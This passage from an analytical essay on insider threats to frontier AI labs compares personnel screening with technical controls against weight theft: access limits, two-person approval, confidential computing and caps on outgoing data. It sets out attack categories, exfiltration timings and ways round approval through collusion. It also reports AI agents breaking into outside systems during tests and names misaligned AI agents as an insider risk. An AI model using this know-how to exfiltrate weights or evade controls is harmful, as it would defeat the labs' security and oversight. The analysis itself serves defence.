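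Outside audits depend on someone enforcing them. New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found only 18 published audits among 391 employers. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so the missing audits do not prove that anyone broke it. An auditor of an insider-risk tool would need to see the cases it flagged, what happened to each person, and every search a manager requested, not just a published summary. The six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December could give them that access, but nothing made public so far requires it.

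## Could screening stop the theft of weights?

Screening could prevent only some of the thefts that rely on a willing insider, which makes its harms harder to accept. A foreign intelligence service that wants a model can recruit an engineer, but it can also trick one, or break in through a software flaw without involving anyone at the lab. How much screening could achieve therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from people who choose to help a thief, and on how many of them other defences would stop anyway.

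### Which attacks need an insider?

In its 2024 report, RAND listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights, and found that the vast majority had already worked in the real world. It grouped the methods into nine categories but did not sort them by the insider's role, so the roles in the second column below are an interpretation of RAND's descriptions. The third column also draws on the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about the theft of know-how.

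| Category (number of methods) | Part played by an insider | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence, or working through people (5) | Willing in bribery, planted candidates and deals with the lab's leaders; coerced in extortion; often unwitting when an investor gains leverage over the lab | Even minor criminals can threaten someone; training and placing candidates suits capable states |
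| Stolen or abused credentials (4) | Often tricked or careless | Almost anyone, because tricking staff is cheap |
| Ways round the main security system (3) | Often careless, for example leaving a spare copy unprotected | Even amateurs, if the lab has misconfigured something |
| Physical access (7) | Usually none, though someone may plug in a USB stick they found | Anyone from burglars to armies, depending on the method |
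| Supply chain (3) | None at the lab | Amateurs can tamper with open-source software; compromising hardware is much harder |
| Unauthorised code (4) | Usually none | Amateurs can exploit old flaws; states and other large organisations collect undisclosed ones |
| Flaws in the access controls (4) | None | Skilled hackers; secretly weakened encryption is mostly the work of states |
| Eavesdropping and attacks on isolated networks (3) | Usually none | Experts disagreed, especially about reading data from a machine's stray signals |
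| Attacks specific to AI (5) | None | Experts agreed only that they were very uncertain |

Only three of the 38 methods depend on a willing insider: bribery or other voluntary cooperation, planting a candidate, and access that the lab's leaders have agreed to. That count doesn't measure risk, because one bribe could be more likely than a dozen exotic attacks. An insider can also use many of the other methods more easily than an outsider, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. But RAND judged eight methods feasible for states but not for criminals or lone insiders, so the attackers a lab fears most have the most ways to steal weights without an insider.

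An insider can also be both willing and tricked. RAND points out that a recruiter can lie about who they are and tailor the story to the employee's beliefs. A recruiter might pose as a transparency campaigner to an engineer who thinks labs should be more open, and tell a different story to one who wants AI to slow down. Either engineer could pass a loyalty test and sincerely deny knowing any foreign agent.

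A recent break-in at OpenAI did not need an insider's cooperation. According to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), researchers at the security start-up Hacktron took less than 72 hours to get from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to its internal code repository. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they combined two critical flaws to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts, then reached the repository through a coding tool connected to one account. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. A background check on the account's owner would not have helped, but behaviour monitoring might have, because it can detect unusual activity on an account, whoever is using it.

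### Has an employee ever stolen frontier weights?

There appears to be no publicly known case of a lab's own employee stealing frontier weights. In the two leaks that RAND mentions, neither company blamed its staff. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Mistral's chief executive attributed its early 2024 leak to an employee of a customer with early access. Screening Mistral's own staff would not have stopped that person.

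The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The known thefts by AI lab insiders, such as Ding's, involved trade secrets. Unlike weights, a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they build afterwards. Some experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought an important idea could be passed on in a 30-minute call, which limits on network traffic can't prevent. But screening for disloyalty would miss the careless talk that also worried these experts.

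### Controls that don't depend on judging people

A lab can make weights harder to steal without judging which staff are trustworthy, most simply by giving fewer people access. For its third security level, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. If 2,000 people now have access, a limit of 100 would cut the number of people a spy could usefully recruit by 95 per cent. The risk would fall by less, because the spy could concentrate on the remaining 100.

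Hardened interfaces let people use the weights without being able to read the file. A researcher fine-tuning a model, for instance, could send in training data and receive only the calculations needed for the next step. An interface with a function that returns one weight at a time would be unsafe, because a short program could call it a trillion times and reassemble the model. For work that needs more freedom, RAND suggests an isolated room that nobody can enter or leave with a storage device.

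With two-person control, an engineer who wants to steal the weights has to deceive or recruit a colleague. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every full copy, and that at least two approve any change to security-critical code. The software must not have a "force" option that skips approval. At a higher security level, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

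Confidential computing protects the weights while a chip is using them. They stay encrypted everywhere else, and the key never leaves a protected area of the hardware. Only a program that the lab has checked in advance can run there, and it can output the model's answers but not the weights or the key. An administrator with full control of the server would see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the technique, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. Commercial versions still lack protection against physical attacks.

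Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft because the weights are a large file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. The table also includes two of RAND's suggested limits and a compressed copy at half a byte per parameter, which RAND warns could still perform well.

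| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 5 per cent of the full file's size per year | 20 years | 10 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 143 years |

A connection limited to 10 megabits per second could still send customers some 200,000 words of English text a second, at about six bytes a word. A thief could copy the weights in nine days by using the whole connection, but this would cut those customers off. Using a tenth of it would be less conspicuous but would take three months. Services that send images or video need a much higher limit, which leaves more room to hide a theft. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them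 ineffective and very disruptive.

The limits don't apply to someone who walks out with a storage device either, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. So RAND's stricter security levels also ban personal devices near the weights and call for staff to remove or seal the USB ports.

All of these controls, unlike a hiring screen, also hinder a hacker who has stolen an honest employee's password. A cap on outgoing data, for example, applies equally to a spy, a blackmailed engineer and an intruder in another country.

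### What does it cost to close off access?

Labs haven't adopted all of these controls, partly because they slow people down. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, describes the problem at OpenAI, which kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. According to five people familiar with the company's practices, staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some concluded that the leadership cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

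The size and complexity of the repository may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. A court filing cited in the same report alleges that Alfozan, the engineer in the bugging case, used one of OpenAI's internal AI tools to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Such tools make broad access riskier because an insider no longer has to know where to look.

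OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access rules, and that its shared repository does not contain model weights. The report is therefore better evidence of a risk to know-how than of a risk to weights. It also gives some idea of the staff and speed a company might have to give up to tighten security. One source said that the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August 2026. Will DePue, a former researcher, wrote that leaders in such a close race "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

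The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes a similar conflict over tests of new models. Two employees emailed executives about weak security months before the company's AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

The hardened interfaces would also disrupt researchers' work. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so it would not work with any of these interfaces. A lab would have to rebuild the software or send its users to an isolated room. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff how stricter security would affect the work they want to do, and designing the controls around their answers. Screening interrupts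 this work less, which may explain some of its appeal to managers. But it shifts part of the burden from the company, which avoids some delays, to the people it wrongly flags.

### A rough model of the risk

A simple model can compare screening with two-person control. All its inputs are assumptions, and its results are in percentage points of a lab's total risk of theft.

Suppose 40 per cent of the risk comes from willing insiders, and a tenth of those insiders were already hostile when the lab hired them, somewhat more than the 6 per cent in the British study of known insiders. A hiring screen that catches half of the hostile applicants cuts the total risk by 40 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2 percentage points. Monitoring that stops 30 per cent of the remaining willing insiders, who account for 38 points, cuts the risk by another 11.4 points, for a total of 13.4. Two-person control that stops 70 per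 cent of willing insiders cuts the risk by 28 points without any screening.

These gains can't be added together. Once two-person control is in place, willing insiders account for only 12 points. The hiring screen then removes 0.6 of a point and monitoring removes 3.4, for a total of 4 points instead of 13.4. This assumes that each measure works as well on people the others have missed as it does on anyone else.

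The next table changes one or two inputs at a time.

| Change to the example | Hiring screen | Monitoring, after the hiring screen | Two-person control alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 11.4 | 28 |
| Willing insiders account for 10% of the risk | 0.5 | 2.9 | 7 |
| Half of willing insiders were hostile when hired | 10 | 9 | 28 |
| Willing insiders account for 80% of the risk, and half were hostile when hired | 20 | 18 | 56 |
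| The hiring screen catches a tenth of hostile applicants | 0.4 | 11.9 | 28 |
| Two-person control stops 20% of willing insiders | 2 | 11.4 | 8 |

A hiring screen is most valuable if foreign states are planting many people in labs and the screen can recognise them. The second condition is doubtful, because a state can choose candidates with clean records. Monitoring does better in most rows of the table because it also covers people who turn against the lab after they are hired, but it is optimistic to assume that it would stop 30 per cent of them. Google's system would have found three or four of 15 volunteers, and a lab might not stop everyone it finds in time.

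With the original inputs, the two kinds of screening together beat two-person control only if two-person control stops fewer than about a third of willing insiders. That could easily happen at a lab where colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them, or where some copies of the weights sit outside the system. Screening therefore matters most at labs with weak technical controls. Some labs may have weak controls today, but that is also a reason to fix them.

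Willing insiders could account for a larger share of the risk as defences against hackers improve. If a lab cut the risk from everything else from 60 points to 10, willing insiders would account for 80 per cent of what remained. A state that could no longer break in would also have more reason to recruit someone, while one that found recruitment too difficult might put more effort into hacking. The model doesn't include these changes of tactics. It also doesn't count the effect of two-person control and monitoring on hackers who use stolen accounts, so it probably understates the benefit of both measures.

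### What screening adds to technical controls

Supporters of screening can object that the model counts only the people screening catches, not those it deters. If knowing about the monitoring discouraged a fifth of willing insiders from trying, it would cut the risk by 8 points before anyone raised an alert. RAND recommends telling staff that the lab monitors their use of the weights for this reason. It also notes that some integrity tests deter misconduct even though it is unclear how well they predict it. But two-person control should also deter people, since a thief would need a colleague's approval. Neither measure is likely to have much effect on someone if a foreign government is threatening their family.

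A better argument is that screening protects against colluding pairs, which can defeat two-person control. Four hostile people among 2,000 can form six pairs. If screening removes two of them, only one pair remains. Screening and two-person control can therefore reinforce each other, which the model does not allow for. A lab can get some of the same protection more cheaply by choosing the approver at random. A hostile engineer among those 2,000 people would then have about a 1 in 670 chance of drawing one of the other three, provided they couldn't keep asking until one came up. An honest approver who doesn't understand the request, as with Microsoft's digital escorts, is probably a more common problem, and screening for loyalty doesn't address it.

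The hardest objection to answer is that somebody has to run the technical controls. An administrator may be able to raise the limit on outgoing data, add a name to the access list or delete the log that recorded the change. A limit that depends on settings therefore requires trust in the people who can change them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces its limits on outgoing data at the network level, whereas RAND's fourth security level calls for limits built into the hardware.

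RAND's stricter levels reduce this dependence. They include cables that physically limit how much data they can carry, logs that nobody can edit, and eventually sealed devices that can run a model but have no function for releasing its weights. People still have to design, install and inspect this equipment. The lab's leaders could also order staff to bypass it, so RAND advises labs to tell employees how to alert outside authorities, such as the FBI, if they suspect illegitimate access. Personnel screening doesn't cover AI agents with staff-level access, a gap that *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* identifies in US government programmes.

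Technical controls therefore leave a small group of people the lab still has to trust. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for everyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. At its fourth security level, it adds a reliability programme for people with direct access, modelled on the one for US nuclear weapons staff. If only 20 people can copy the weights and a few dozen more maintain the controls, investigators could interview each of them and read their files without using AI to decide whom to look at first.
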